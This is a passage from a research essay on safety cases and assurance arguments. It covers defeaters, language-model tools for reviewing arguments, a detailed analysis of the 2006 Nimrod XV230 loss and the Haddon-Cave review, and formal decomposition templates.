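A safety case for air traffic control can run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, according to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025). The paper also describes a warning by Tim Kelly, whose review method the GSN standard adopted, that reviewers who have to extract the argument from a large document may comment mainly on its presentation.

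Irrelevant detail makes an argument longer. In *Preventing Omission of Key Evidence Fallacy in Process-based Argumentations*, Ul Muram, Gallina and Gómez Rodríguez note that irrelevant evidence cannot itself make a system fail, but it may distract a reviewer into accepting a weak argument. The irrelevant premises about flight crew training in the aircraft separation case could have this effect. Both Kelly and Ul Muram and colleagues are predicting how reviewers are likely to behave. Researchers could measure the effect by adding harmless pages to a faulty argument and checking whether fewer people find the fault.

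A missing side-claim is hard to notice because there is no sentence to disagree with. A reviewer of the original infusion pump argument has to realise that it assumes only the motor moves fluid before they can doubt that assumption. An ambiguous word can hide the same kind of gap. Yuan and colleagues give the example of authors who use "safety", "reliability" and "dependability" interchangeably. A pump that gives the same overdose every time is reliable but unsafe.

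A reviewer who knows less about the system than the author can ask questions, but an author who forgot that fluid can flow by gravity will probably leave it out of the answers too. This explanation is also reasonable but rests on argument.

### What researchers have measured

The most direct test would be the kind of experiment Graydon proposed in 2015, in which researchers count the errors people miss. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), Graydon and Lehman were still calling for experiments on how well people supervise arguments that software has written.

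Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, measured how far two reviewers agreed when rating defeaters that a language model had written for two safety cases. One case covered a car's adaptive cruise control, and the other covered the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams. A good defeater states what is wrong, where in the argument the problem is and why it matters. The reviewers scored each of these three parts 0 if it was absent, 1 if it was generic and 2 if it was specific.

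To allow for agreement by luck, Rohlinger and colleagues used Cohen's kappa:

`κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)`

`p_o` is the share of items on which the reviewers agreed, and `p_e` is the share on which they would have agreed by chance, given how often each used each mark. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level expected by chance. For the "why" part of the cruise control defeaters, the reviewers agreed on 42 of 75, so `p_o` was 0.56. But one reviewer had given a 2 to 55 defeaters and the other to 50, so they would have agreed on about 57% by chance, and kappa was −0.02. The highest kappa across both safety cases and all three parts was 0.44.

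Rohlinger and colleagues conclude that expert judgement is subjective. But kappa was low partly because most defeaters got the top mark, which makes chance agreement high. The reviewers were also rating doubts that someone else had already written down, so their ratings don't measure how many faults they would have noticed in the arguments themselves.

A user study in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) offers a better hint. Eight practitioners developed safety cases with the help of a language model. About 23% of the defeaters (doubts about the argument) came only from the practitioners and about 30% only from the model. The practitioners had evidently overlooked some doubts, but the study had no complete list of the real faults, so we cannot turn these figures into a rate of missed errors.

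### Recording doubts in the argument

Yu and colleagues note that the four stages of the GSN standard's review procedure get progressively harder, so a reviewer is already tired when they reach the last and hardest stage, judging whether the premises are enough. For this stage, the standard lists six things to consider: coverage, dependency, definition, directness, relevance and robustness. To check coverage, a reviewer might ask whether the pump's two subclaims address every way fluid can reach the patient.

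*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) explains how a reviewer can record such a question in the safety case itself. The reviewer attaches a doubt to the exact claim, side-claim, step or piece of evidence that seems wrong. The doubt can start as vaguely as "I think there's something missing here". The software then treats the affected claim and every claim that depends on it as unsupported, so nobody can call the case complete until someone has dealt with the doubt.

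Someone then investigates the doubt and writes a small argument for or against it beneath it. If the doubt is right, the author has to change the safety case and possibly the system. If it is wrong, the argument against it can stay in the case for later reviewers who have the same doubt. If the doubt is right but insignificant, the author may instead accept it as a residual risk and explain why the risk is tolerable.

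Bloomfield and colleagues' software assumes that every step is sound until somebody objects. They chose this over having reviewers tick each step they accept because an objection, unlike a tick, records a reason. The disadvantage is that an unexamined step looks the same as one a reviewer has examined and accepted. A team can guard against this by working through every element of the argument, as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends.

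The record also has to stay useful when the system changes. Gohar and colleagues drew up 16 criteria for documenting a defeater, which include the version of the system, the expertise of the people involved and the events that should reopen the question. For example, an engineer might reject a doubt about a pump's battery because the supplier tests every cell. The manufacturer should reconsider that doubt if it changes supplier.

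### Following one doubt to its resolution

Bloomfield and colleagues work through the example of a newly installed electric light. The claim is that the light is OK. Its three subclaims are that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK, and the side-claim is that nothing else needs considering.

1. A reviewer attaches a doubt to the side-claim: these three cases are not enough. The side-claim becomes unsupported, and so does the claim that the light is OK.
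2. An engineer looks for something that would confirm the doubt, and realises that the bulb, the switch or the wiring might work now but soon fail. Any one of these would be enough.
3. The engineer starts with the bulb. This installation uses only LEDs and bulbs with a label promising 10,000 hours. The bulb is an LED, so the engineer rules out the possibility that it will soon wear out.
4. Nobody has yet examined how long the switch and the wiring will last. The doubt therefore remains open and the top claim remains unsupported.
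5. The author accepts that future failures matter and rewrites the top claim. It now states that the light works and should continue to work for a given time under a given pattern of use. The argument gets one branch about the present and another about the future, and the investigation from steps 2 to 4 becomes the basis of the second branch.
6. The author marks the doubt as addressed and adds a note about what changed.

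In practice, the author would probably go straight from step 2 to step 5. Bloomfield and colleagues developed the middle steps to show how their software handles a half-finished investigation.

A reviewer can start the process that fixes a fault without diagnosing the fault correctly. The reviewer here had complained about a missing case, but the underlying problem was that "OK" could mean "OK today" or "OK for the next few years". Bloomfield and colleagues say in a footnote that a more fully developed example would probably have directed the doubt at the missing definition.

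### Arguing that the system is unsafe

Some engineers prefer to build the entire case by eliminative argumentation, in which the author starts from the claim that the system is unsafe and tries to refute every reason for believing it. For the light, the author would start from the claim that it is faulty, then show that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are not faulty. Charles Weinstock, John Goodenough and Ari Klein developed the method from an idea that Francis Bacon proposed for science in 1620.

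This works only if the list of reasons is complete. The author has to assume that a faulty light must have a faulty bulb, switch or wiring:

`light faulty ⇒ bulb faulty ∨ switch faulty ∨ wiring faulty`

Here `∨` means "or". If "OK" means "not faulty", this is logically equivalent to the assumption behind the ordinary argument:

`bulb OK ∧ switch OK ∧ wiring OK ⇒ light OK`

If we count a light that won't come on as faulty, a power cut would refute both versions. Any advantage of the eliminative version must therefore come from its effect on people. Someone who asks what could make the light fail may well think of the power supply sooner than someone who asks why the light works. Bloomfield and colleagues cite reports of successful use on real systems, but a successful project cannot show that its engineers found more faults than they would have otherwise. *Supporting Assurance Case Development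 Using Generative AI* warns that the method does not guarantee that engineers will find every relevant defeater.

An author can also keep the ordinary argument and write a counter-case against it. SCSC distinguishes three kinds of challenge: a rebuttal argues for the opposite conclusion, an undercutting challenge attacks the reasoning, and an undermining challenge casts doubt on the evidence. GSN has an extension for drawing these challenges and the replies to them.

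In SCSC's example, the claim is that a team has identified all threats to a system. The team held a structured brainstorm, guided by keywords, and recorded the results in a register. One challenge is that structured brainstorms are not a good approach, and the reply is that standards recommend them. Another is that someone has found a threat missing from the register, and the reply is that this threat is unrealistic where the system will operate.

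In the diagram, the replies defeat both challenges, but neither reply is very satisfying. A standard's recommendation can show that brainstorming is accepted practice, but not that this team thought of everything. If the team never considered the unregistered threat, a reviewer might reasonably wonder what else it missed. An author who writes both the challenges and the replies can stop as soon as the replies look adequate. SCSC acknowledges that it is hard to criticise one's own thinking and suggests that a second person might help.

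It is also unclear when to stop looking for challenges. One suggestion in SCSC's guidance is to apply a fixed set of guide words to every part of the argument, then stop. SCSC notes that this approach depends on the guide words being complete.

### Software that looks for particular fallacies

Yuan and colleagues' 2016 proposal would check for six fallacies, including the fallacy of composition discussed in the previous section. An author or analyst would first translate each sentence in a GSN diagram into a fixed vocabulary, which would have separate terms for "safe" and "reliable", for example. Software could then search for suspicious patterns, such as a circular argument that a system is safe because its process meets a standard and that the process meets the standard because the system is safe. To catch an appeal to the wrong authority, the software would look up each citation in a database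 of what each standard covers.

For some of the fallacies, the software can only check whether a statement is present. Suppose an author argues that a new pump is safe because it is like an older, safe pump. The software would check for a statement that the differences between the pumps are minor. The author could pass this check by adding that statement, but a person would still have to find out whether it was true. Much also depends on the translation, because whoever turns "the pump gives the dose" into the fixed vocabulary has to decide what "gives" means.

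Ul Muram and colleagues' tool looks for missing evidence in arguments that a company followed the development process a standard requires. They illustrate it with the European standard for space software. Engineers enter the standard's requirements and a model of their planned process, with its tasks, roles and documents. The tool compares the two and lists any requirement for which the plan lacks needed details, such as the skills of the person responsible for a design task. Once the engineers fill the gaps, the tool generates the argument from the corrected plan.

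Ul Muram and colleagues describe the resulting arguments as free from omissions of key evidence. This can be true only relative to the standard, because the tool checks the arguments against the standard's fixed list. If the standard omits a danger, the tool cannot detect that evidence about it is missing. It also cannot determine whether a designer with the listed skills will produce a safe design.

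### Language models that suggest doubts

Language models can read an argument written in ordinary sentences, so nobody has to translate it first. In an early test, *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) gave GPT-3.5 one claim at a time and asked it to find defeaters. The claims came from the Large Hadron Collider case, for which people had already recorded 103 defeaters, and from a small argument about a drone's battery, for which they had recorded 20. Two researchers then compared the model's suggestions with these.

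In both cases, GPT-3.5 fully matched more than half of the known defeaters, partly matched more than a third, and missed fewer than 15%. Many of the 17 missed defeaters challenged an unstated assumption behind the claim. For example, one claim in the collider case relied on detecting the loss of a 10-megahertz signal. The human analysts had asked whether that was the right signal to monitor, since another of similar frequency might give a false indication, but GPT-3.5 did not raise this possibility. These omissions are a concern because the fault in a decomposition is often an unstated assumption.

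The model also suggested five reasonable defeaters for the drone battery that the researchers had not recorded. One was that the drone might use extra power dodging interference such as birds, which do attack drones. Gohar and Lutz mention that the model also made redundant and far-fetched suggestions, including budget constraints, but they do not count them. Without that count, readers cannot work out the false-alarm rate, which matters because a model can match many known defeaters just by making many suggestions.

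Graydon and Lehman object that models may be repeating published safety cases they saw during training. This could apply to the collider case. It is less likely for the battery argument, which Gohar and Lutz's team had only recently written, but that argument had just six claims. Graydon and Lehman also note that some published defeaters are ordinary failure conditions, such as a loss of power, which engineers should already find in their safety analysis. They ask how much a separate search for defeaters adds.

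Viger's study comes closer to measuring false alarms. Three reviewers assessed 171 defeaters that a model had generated. About 52% gave concrete information about what was wrong, where and why, and about 5% were too irrelevant or incoherent to fix by editing. The eight practitioners in the user study added about 32% of the suggestions they received to their safety cases. The rest were not necessarily false alarms, since a practitioner might leave out a sensible doubt that the case already addressed.

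Viger argues that mistakes matter less when language models suggest defeaters than in other uses. An invented defeater creates false doubt, which makes engineers more cautious, whereas an invented fact in a safety argument creates false confidence. This is a good reason to use models to generate questions rather than answers. But false doubts still take up a reviewer's time, and someone who has worked through a hundred suggestions may feel that the search is complete even though the model has missed the same assumption as the author.

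Rohlinger and colleagues trained a program to rate the suggestions automatically, using defeaters on which the two human reviewers had agreed. Its average F1 score was 0.84. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a program's answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers it finds. Here it measures how well the program predicts the marks people would give a defeater's three parts, not how well it detects faulty arguments. A clear, specific defeater can still be wrong. Some of the marks are easy to guess. On the "why" part of the cruise control defeaters, a program that always answered 2 would have matched the first reviewer 73% of the time.

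### Language models that judge the whole argument

Yu and colleagues asked the language models GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash to review four published assurance cases at each of the four stages in the GSN procedure. They used three kinds of prompt and ran each combination five times, which produced 960 reviews. One of the researchers rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) for how informative, coherent and useful it was.

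Detection and false-alarm rates could not be calculated because companies keep assurance cases confidential, and there was no public set with agreed lists of faults. The ratings therefore measure how good the reviews seemed to a knowledgeable reader. With step-by-step instructions, DeepSeek-R1 did best, averaging about 2 over the three qualities, where lower is better. Its best average for usefulness was 1.55, at the stage that checks how the argument is drawn. At the stage that checks whether the premises are enough, it averaged 2.7, and no other model did better than 3.15.

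One of the four cases, for an infusion pump, contained the goal "'Overinfusion' is mitigated" with nothing beneath it. DeepSeek-R1 spotted this in one of its reviews and suggested adding test results or a hazard analysis. Another goal, about underinfusion, had the same label in the diagram but did have support. Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that both goals lacked evidence, which was a false alarm for the underinfusion goal.

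All four models sometimes failed to notice goals with nothing beneath them. This is a poor result, because a simple program can find every such goal by following the arrows. The models also criticised cases for problems with outside documents they had not been given, as a human reviewer with only the main report might.

The models' scores for the same cases did not agree with one another either. Yu and colleagues calculated a multi-rater version of kappa and got values between −0.16 and 0.15, which is about the level of agreement expected by chance. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025 and much stronger ones have replaced them, so newer models may not make the same mistakes. But researchers would still need assurance cases with known faults to measure how many faults a newer model misses.

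### Safety cases written by language models

Software that helps reviewers can also give them more to review. Graydon and Lehman found 14 works on using language models with assurance arguments, and half of them proposed generating arguments or parts of arguments. Eight described a study of how well the models performed. Some of these studies asked a model questions about notation, although the answers are in manuals online. Others checked whether a model could reproduce small examples from academic papers. Graydon and Lehman concluded that none of these studies showed that a model could handle full safety arguments.

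They worry that language models produce text without regard for whether it is true. To illustrate this, they searched Google for safety cases for "PES", which in this field presumably means programmable electronic systems. The AI-generated summary said that a safety case for "PES, or Personal Protective Equipment" can help to ensure a healthy workplace, then gave a tidy list of claims, evidence and argument. A reader who knew the abbreviation would notice this mistake, but a subtler one in equally confident prose might get through. Viger gives the example of an engineer who asks whether a car's automatic braking is safe at night. The model answers that it is safe because of the infrared sensors, which the car does not have.

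The usual safeguard is to have a person check the machine's argument, but Graydon and Lehman respond that this is a different task from writing one, and that we do not know how well people do it. Automation might also tempt reviewers to take shortcuts. An engineer has to think about where the fluid goes to write an argument about a pump, but can read a finished argument and find nothing obviously wrong without doing so.

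Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, draws a related distinction between people producing good cases despite struggling to write them and producing them because they struggle. A language model that removes the struggle saves time if the struggle is only an obstacle. But if engineers discover what is wrong with their system through that effort, a company could end up with a better-written safety case and a poorer understanding of its product.

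Graydon and Lehman suggest comparing language models with other kinds of help as well as with unaided people. If a model is useful because it has learned common patterns of defeaters, a printed checklist of those patterns might give a human reviewer much of the same benefit.

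## Accidents after a faulty safety argument was accepted

In 2020, Viger and colleagues wrote that approving fallacious safety arguments might lead to the deployment of unsafe systems. They have since claimed that reasoning errors in safety cases have already led to such deployments and caused severe harm. Their references include only one accident investigation, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), in which the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave examined the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod. They also cite Greenwell and colleagues' study of three safety cases, but it examined arguments rather than accidents. The later claim therefore depends mostly on the Nimrod accident.

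The Nimrod case supports the last step of the five-step argument only if a gap in an approved decomposition allowed the accident to happen.

### The fire on XV230

The Nimrod was a reconnaissance aircraft developed from the Comet airliner. XV230 was the first to enter RAF service, in October 1969. On 2 September 2006, it refuelled from a tanker in mid-air and turned towards its surveillance area in Afghanistan. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the crew then received a fire warning from the bomb bay and a smoke warning from under the floor. Within a minute, the fire had broken through the pressure hull. The crew sent a Mayday call and headed for Kandahar, but made their last radio contact five minutes after the first warning. A Harrier pilot flying above them then reported that the Nimrod had exploded. All 14 people on board died.

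An RAF board of inquiry concluded that fuel had most probably escaped during the refuelling, collected in a compartment called a dry bay, and caught fire on an exposed part of a hot-air duct. Haddon-Cave agreed about the duct and thought the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, though it might have leaked from a coupling.

The aircraft's manufacturers had created this danger in three stages. Hawker Siddeley fitted the first hot-air duct in about 1969. British Aerospace connected a cooling system to it in about 1979, which added more hot ducting. In about 1989, British Aerospace also fitted permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment. Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *DesCert*, quote Haddon-Cave's verdict that it would be "extremely unusual" to put an exposed source of ignition beside a potential source of fuel without treating the area as a fire zone and protecting it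 accordingly.

### How the safety case was written and signed off

The Ministry of Defence began requiring safety cases for military aircraft in September 2002. Work on the Nimrod's safety case had started in 2001 and continued until 2005, and cost £400,000. The manufacturer, by then called BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases. The ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

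When BAE Systems handed over its work in 2004, it had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the executive summary of Haddon-Cave's report, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. These groups overlapped, so we cannot add the percentages. The fire hazard from the hot-air ducts (H73) was in both. For many of the open hazards, the company had only vaguely recommended further work. Haddon-Cave found that the company gave the impression at the handover meetings that it had finished the task properly, and that it deliberately did not disclose how much it had left open.

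The project team then assessed the outstanding hazards itself and classified H73 as "Tolerable". Its leader, George Baber, later told the inquest that the team had graded an explosion in the dry bay as "improbable" and should have graded it higher. According to the trade news site Army Technology, he called it a "fundamental design flaw" to have fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot-air pipe. Haddon-Cave called the basis for the team's classifications "manifestly inadequate, flawed and unrealistic".

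Haddon-Cave also blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weak evidence about a rare event, since a fleet with a 2% chance of a fatal fire each year would still have about a 55% chance of getting through 30 years without one. *Exploring the Role and Content of the Safety Case* (Conlin, Brabazon and Lee, 2003) had pointed out a year before the handover that catastrophes are rare, so not having had one does not prove that the safety controls are good enough. Most of the Nimrod's record was also from before British Aerospace fitted the permanent refuelling equipment. The aircraft had flown with that equipment for only about 12 years when work on the safety case began.

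QinetiQ signed off BAE Systems' work without reading any of BAE's reports. The project team also signed off the work, and Haddon-Cave found that the team had neither read the reports carefully nor otherwise checked the work. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) told nuclear engineers that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, had helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed.

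### Which of these faults were in the decomposition

The table groups the Nimrod's faults by kind. The last column shows which ones someone could have found by checking only that the argument's claims followed from their support.

| What went wrong | Kind of fault | Could a check of the logic find it? |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems left hazards open and unclassified, including H73 | Unfinished work | Yes, because a claim that all hazards were under control would have lacked support |
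| The project team classified H73 as "Tolerable" | False subclaim | No |
| The safety case did not address the lack of fire suppression in the bay | Possibly a missing subclaim | Possibly |
| People assumed that 30 years of flying showed the aircraft was safe | Bad inference | Only if someone had written it down as a step |
| BAE Systems concealed the unfinished work, and others signed it off without proper checks | Poor conduct and organisation | No |

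The fatal hazard, H73, was on the safety case's list, although Haddon-Cave wrote that the safety case "missed the key dangers". The engineers had identified the danger from the ducts, but they failed to assess it properly and then classified it wrongly. As with the press in the second section whose cage had a gap, the safety case covered the hazard but contained a false claim about it.

A simple argument about the dry bay shows why better logic might not have helped. To prevent a fire from destroying the aircraft, any one of three things would be enough:

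`fuel stays out ∨ nothing can ignite it ∨ a system puts the fire out in time ⇒ no catastrophic fire in the bay`

This step is valid, and someone could check it without knowing anything about aircraft. But for XV230 all three conditions were false. Fuel could reach the bay, part of the duct was exposed and hot, and the bay had no fire suppression system. The author of a safety case would have needed to support one of the conditions with evidence, and anyone who tried honestly would have found that the aircraft needed a modification.

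The documented failures in the handling of H73 are that BAE Systems did not finish assessing it and that the project team then underestimated it. The reasoning about H73 may also have had gaps. Haddon-Cave names the refuelling modification as a fire risk alongside the ducts. If the engineers considered leaking couplings but not an overflow during refuelling, they left out one way for fuel to enter the bay, much as the infusion pump argument left out gravity. That omission would make the decomposition seriously faulty.

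In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave listed twelve shortcomings of military safety cases in general. Most concern how people produced and used them. For example, the documents were too long, outside consultants wrote them, and auditors looked at the process instead of the content. Only one clearly describes a gap between subclaims and a claim: safety cases for old aircraft described the aircraft as the manufacturer had designed them and left out decades of deterioration. If the subclaims are about a new aircraft and the claim is about the same aircraft thirty years later, the argument also needs a side-claim that ageing has not made the aircraft less safe, which may well be false for a worn aircraft.

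### Would a check of the logic have stopped the approval?

The check should have been enough to stop the sign-off if someone had made it at the handover in 2004. A claim that the engineers had dealt with all hazards does not follow when 40% of the hazards are still open. The software that Bloomfield and colleagues describe treats a claim as unsupported while a doubt about it remains unresolved. It would have displayed the problem at the top of the argument if someone had entered the open hazards as doubts. A person comparing the claim with a list of the hazards would also have found the problem, without translating the argument into symbols.

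After the project team had classified the outstanding hazards, the same check would probably have found nothing wrong, because if every hazard on a complete list is tolerable, then no hazard is intolerable. The argument would have been valid, but its top claim would have relied on the mistake about H73. To find the mistake, a reviewer would have had to question the classification, preferably after looking inside the dry bay.

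A correct classification would probably have changed the decision. According to a BBC report copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, Baber told the inquest that the Nimrod would not have been passed as safe to fly if the team had known in 2004 what it knew later. Haddon-Cave concluded that a safety case drawn up "with proper skill, care and attention" would have prevented the loss. Neither man said that valid reasoning was what had been missing. Both spoke with hindsight, but an engineer could have recognised beforehand that an exposed hot duct near fuel was dangerous.

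The case also does not show that informal arguments are hard to check, because QinetiQ's representatives had not read the reports. Viger and colleagues suppose instead that a reviewer reads an informal argument and fails to see its fault. An unread formal proof would have been just as useless. A machine check might have helped, but only if the rules prevented anyone from signing while it reported open hazards, and then the rule would have provided more of the protection than the notation.

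Shankar and colleagues make a better argument that the structure of the safety case mattered. They believe it drew attention away from a simple requirement, that fuel and ignition should never meet outside the combustion chamber. They want designers to choose arguments in which any flaw is easy to see. If the safety case had rested on the claim that every heat source was physically and thermally isolated from fuel, an inspector could have refuted it by examining one bay. This is plausible, and it gives authors a good reason to choose their subclaims carefully. But someone would still have had to carry out the inspection, and the advantage would have come from choosing a claim that was easy to test rather than from making the argument valid, since an author could also fit a long list of hazard classifications into a valid argument.

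Haddon-Cave traced many of these failures to the organisation. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of his report, describes how the part of the ministry that supported the RAF's aircraft had to cut its output costs by 20% in about five years while being repeatedly reorganised. In 1998, a team reviewing the Nimrod fleet warned of a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands. Officials dismissed the warning as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Baber said he sometimes lacked supervision and felt "abandoned" after the ministry removed a level of management above him. Haddon-Cave considered these pressures a significant cause of the accident, though not an excuse for the people who signed.

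*The Nimrod Review* is therefore good evidence that people can approve a very bad safety case for an unsafe aircraft, but much weaker evidence that a faulty decomposition misled them. XV230 had also been in service for over 30 years when work on the safety case started, so the approval kept a dangerous aircraft flying and wasn't really a decision to deploy one.

*Ethical Assurance* (2021) notes that sceptics can cite the accident as a reason to doubt that safety cases work at all, and replies that the failure was partly due to a malaise among the people who produced this one. That reply is fair, but organisations under financial pressure are common, and a method that works only when everyone involved is diligent would be a weak safeguard. Regulators therefore need to know how safety cases perform when people are not diligent.

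### The altitude warning system

The other accident involved the failure of a minimum safe altitude warning system, which is meant to warn when an aircraft is flying dangerously low. It was one of the accidents that led Greenwell and colleagues to study fallacies.

The failure gave them a reason to look for fallacies, but it doesn't establish that anyone had written a safety case for the warning system before the accident, or that a reviewer had approved a faulty one. They introduce the example without describing such a document or specifying which step of the reasoning failed. After an accident, an investigator can always reconstruct an argument by asking what people must have believed to think the system was safe. The reconstruction may reveal a real gap in their thinking, but it can't show that informal writing hid the gap from a reviewer if there was no document to review.

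The causal link is also less direct than for the Nimrod. A warning system of this kind matters only once an aircraft is too low, so something else must have gone wrong first. To show that a faulty decomposition contributed to the accident, an investigator would need to identify the missing subclaim, then show that the warning failed because of it and that a working warning would have given the crew enough time to climb. Without those details, we cannot count this accident as evidence for or against the last step of the five-step argument.

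Greenwell and colleagues also give a general reason for connecting accidents with faulty safety cases. They argue that a failure is either an event that engineers anticipated but considered very unlikely, or one that they did not anticipate. In the second case, the safety case must have been defective, because its estimate of the total risk included only anticipated events.

The second half of this reasoning is persuasive, and it covers the missing hazards that Viger and colleagues worry about. But it would miss the Nimrod accident, which counts as anticipated because the engineers had foreseen a fire at the ducts and the project team had judged an explosion in the bay improbable. An anticipated accident can be bad luck, where an event correctly estimated at one in a million happens, or it can follow from a bad estimate, where the true chance was far higher. Investigators therefore have to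 check how the engineers arrived at the estimate as well as whether they listed the hazard. An unanticipated accident does not prove that the reasoning was poor either, since even a careful search can miss a hazard.

### Systems approved without a written argument

Systems can also fail when nobody has written a safety argument for them. The Nimrod's manufacturers introduced all three of its design flaws between about 1969 and 1989, long before the Ministry of Defence required safety cases. Whatever checks the ministry and the manufacturers used at the time, they allowed fuel and a hot duct in the same part of the aircraft. The later safety case failed to correct this mistake.

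Civil aviation, which relies mainly on compliance with detailed rules, has had similar accidents. In 1998, a Swissair MD-11 crashed off Canada after a fire that most likely began when an electrical arc above the cockpit ceiling ignited the flammable covering on nearby insulation. Canadian investigators, quoted by Aerossurance, found that the aircraft's circuit breakers, which were similar to those in general use, could not protect against every kind of arc. They recommended a new mandatory test of how aircraft wiring fails. The flaw was in the certification rules, so an aircraft could comply with all of them and still be vulnerable.

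Conlin and colleagues argue that writing an argument down makes such weaknesses easier to see. Once an author has written out each part of Toulmin's model, a regulator can ask whether any part is missing or weak. In their example, a company describes its safety management system and mentions adapting it from an international standard. The unstated argument is that the system must be good because of where it came from. If the company had to write this out, a regulator would probably ask why a system designed for other companies suits this one.

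This is a sensible argument for writing things down, although Conlin and colleagues do not test it by comparing approvals made with and without written arguments. It also depends on someone reading what is written and objecting. Major Holden, a former railway inspector, told the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail accident that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Haddon-Cave quoted this evidence because he had found the same problem in military aviation.

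A safety case that nobody challenges may do harm. Haddon-Cave said in his speech that some safety cases had become "positively dangerous" because they gave people a false sense of security. In November 2004, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, and he thought this should have been a "wake up call". An engineer who believes experts have already dealt with the ducts might take such an incident less seriously than one who knows nobody has examined them. But people at the ministry believed the Nimrod was safe before BAE Systems began its work, so we can't tell how much false confidence the safety case added.

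Because there was a written record, Haddon-Cave could follow a numbered hazard from BAE Systems' unfinished assessment to the project team's classification, and name the people responsible at each stage. No comparable single document existed for the decisions of 1969, 1979 and 1989. Tracing the failure could not save the crew of XV230, but it helped him recommend specific changes for other aircraft. He wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable", but proposed renaming them "Risk Cases" so that authors would no longer assume the system was safe. He also recommended that the armed services and their regulator write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft.

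### What a fair comparison would need

To find out whether written safety arguments prevent accidents, researchers would need to compare systems approved with and without them that have similar hazards, ages, workloads and maintenance budgets. Comparing the Nimrod with a new airliner would mostly measure the difference between an overworked military aircraft designed in the 1960s and a new, better-maintained one. Comparing an industry before and after it adopted safety cases, as with the fall in offshore accidents after Piper Alpha, is also unreliable because technology and enforcement usually change at the same time.

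Researchers would also have to read the documents before sorting them into the two groups. Conlin and colleagues complained that many British safety cases were largely descriptions of equipment and management, with a risk assessment attached that was only weakly connected to the measures against the risks. A regulator might have approved such a document under safety case law without seeing a complete argument. If researchers counted it as a written argument because of its title, they would underestimate any benefit of real arguments.

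Serious accidents are too rare for a small comparison to settle much. Suppose aircraft with written arguments had five fatal accidents, and similar aircraft without them had ten over the same number of flying hours. Even if the two methods of approval were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 30% of the time. Researchers could get more data by including less serious events, such as fuel leaks and small fires, but companies with better safety practices may report more of these.

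A study of decompositions in particular would need safety cases for systems that have not had accidents. Suppose investigators examine 20 systems that failed and find a faulty decomposition in the safety cases of 8. If 8 out of 20 similar systems without accidents had the same kind of fault, the study would give no reason to think that the faults contributed to the failures. The people judging the arguments should not know which systems failed, because someone who has read about a fire will look for an omission about fire in the argument and will probably find one.

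Studying approval decisions directly would be quicker than waiting for accidents. Researchers could take a design with a known danger, such as a hot duct beside a fuel tank, and ask experienced reviewers whether they would approve it. Some reviewers would receive only the drawings, test results and hazard list, and others would also receive a written argument. The researchers would count how many reviewers in each group rejected the design because of the duct, and how many rejected a safe version of it. They would also need to give the reviewers a realistic deadline and several hundred other pages to read, so that the conditions resembled those in which people signed off the Nimrod's safety case.

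## Proving decompositions with formal logic

Viger and colleagues also proposed a remedy in their 2020 paper warning about fallacious safety arguments. They thought it unrealistic to translate a whole safety case into logic, because engineers would find the result too complex to write and understand. Instead, they formalised several common kinds of decomposition and proved the conditions under which each is deductive. They turned the results into templates that engineers could use to write new safety cases or examine existing ones.

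### Templates that come with a proof

In a 2025 article on product families, Murphy and colleagues define a template as a form of claim, a rule for producing subclaims, and a condition. The template is valid if the subclaims establish the claim whenever the condition holds. An expert has to prove a template valid only once, and every engineer who fills it in can rely on that proof.

The table shows the template for dividing up a domain, where `∀` means "for every".

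| Part of the template | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | `∀x ∈ S, P(x)` (everything in the set S has property P) |
| What the author enters | Sets X₁ to Xₙ |
| Subclaims | `∀x ∈ Xᵢ, P(x)`, one for each set |
| Condition | `S ⊆ X₁ ∪ … ∪ Xₙ` (the sets cover S) |

This template could have exposed the gap in EUROCONTROL's region-by-region airspace argument. If S is the set of all pairs of aircraft and each Xᵢ contains the pairs inside one region, the condition fails, because pairs whose aircraft are in different regions are in none of the Xᵢ. A reviewer could find this gap without knowing anything about air traffic. But if the author had taken S to be the set of all points in the airspace, the condition would have held, and the gap would have been in the choice of S, which the template does not check.

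Another template is for arguments that rely on a model checker, a program that explores every state a model can reach. In Murphy and colleagues' example, the claim is that whenever a system raises an alarm, it eventually reaches a safe state. Engineers write this as `G(Alarm ⇒ F(Safe))`, where `G` means "always" and `F` means "eventually". The template produces three subclaims:

- The formula correctly expresses the claim.
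- The model checker found no violation of the formula.
- If the model checker finds no violation, every run of the model satisfies the formula.

The condition is that the engineers checked the same model that the claim is about. The proof then joins two inclusions:

`runs of the model ⊆ runs the formula allows ⊆ runs the claim allows`

After the model checker finishes without an error, an engineer might write down only the second subclaim. The template adds the other two, and the one about the formula is easy to get wrong. "Eventually" has no time limit, so a pump that took a week to reach a safe state would satisfy the formula, although a hospital would expect the claim to mean that the pump gets there sooner.

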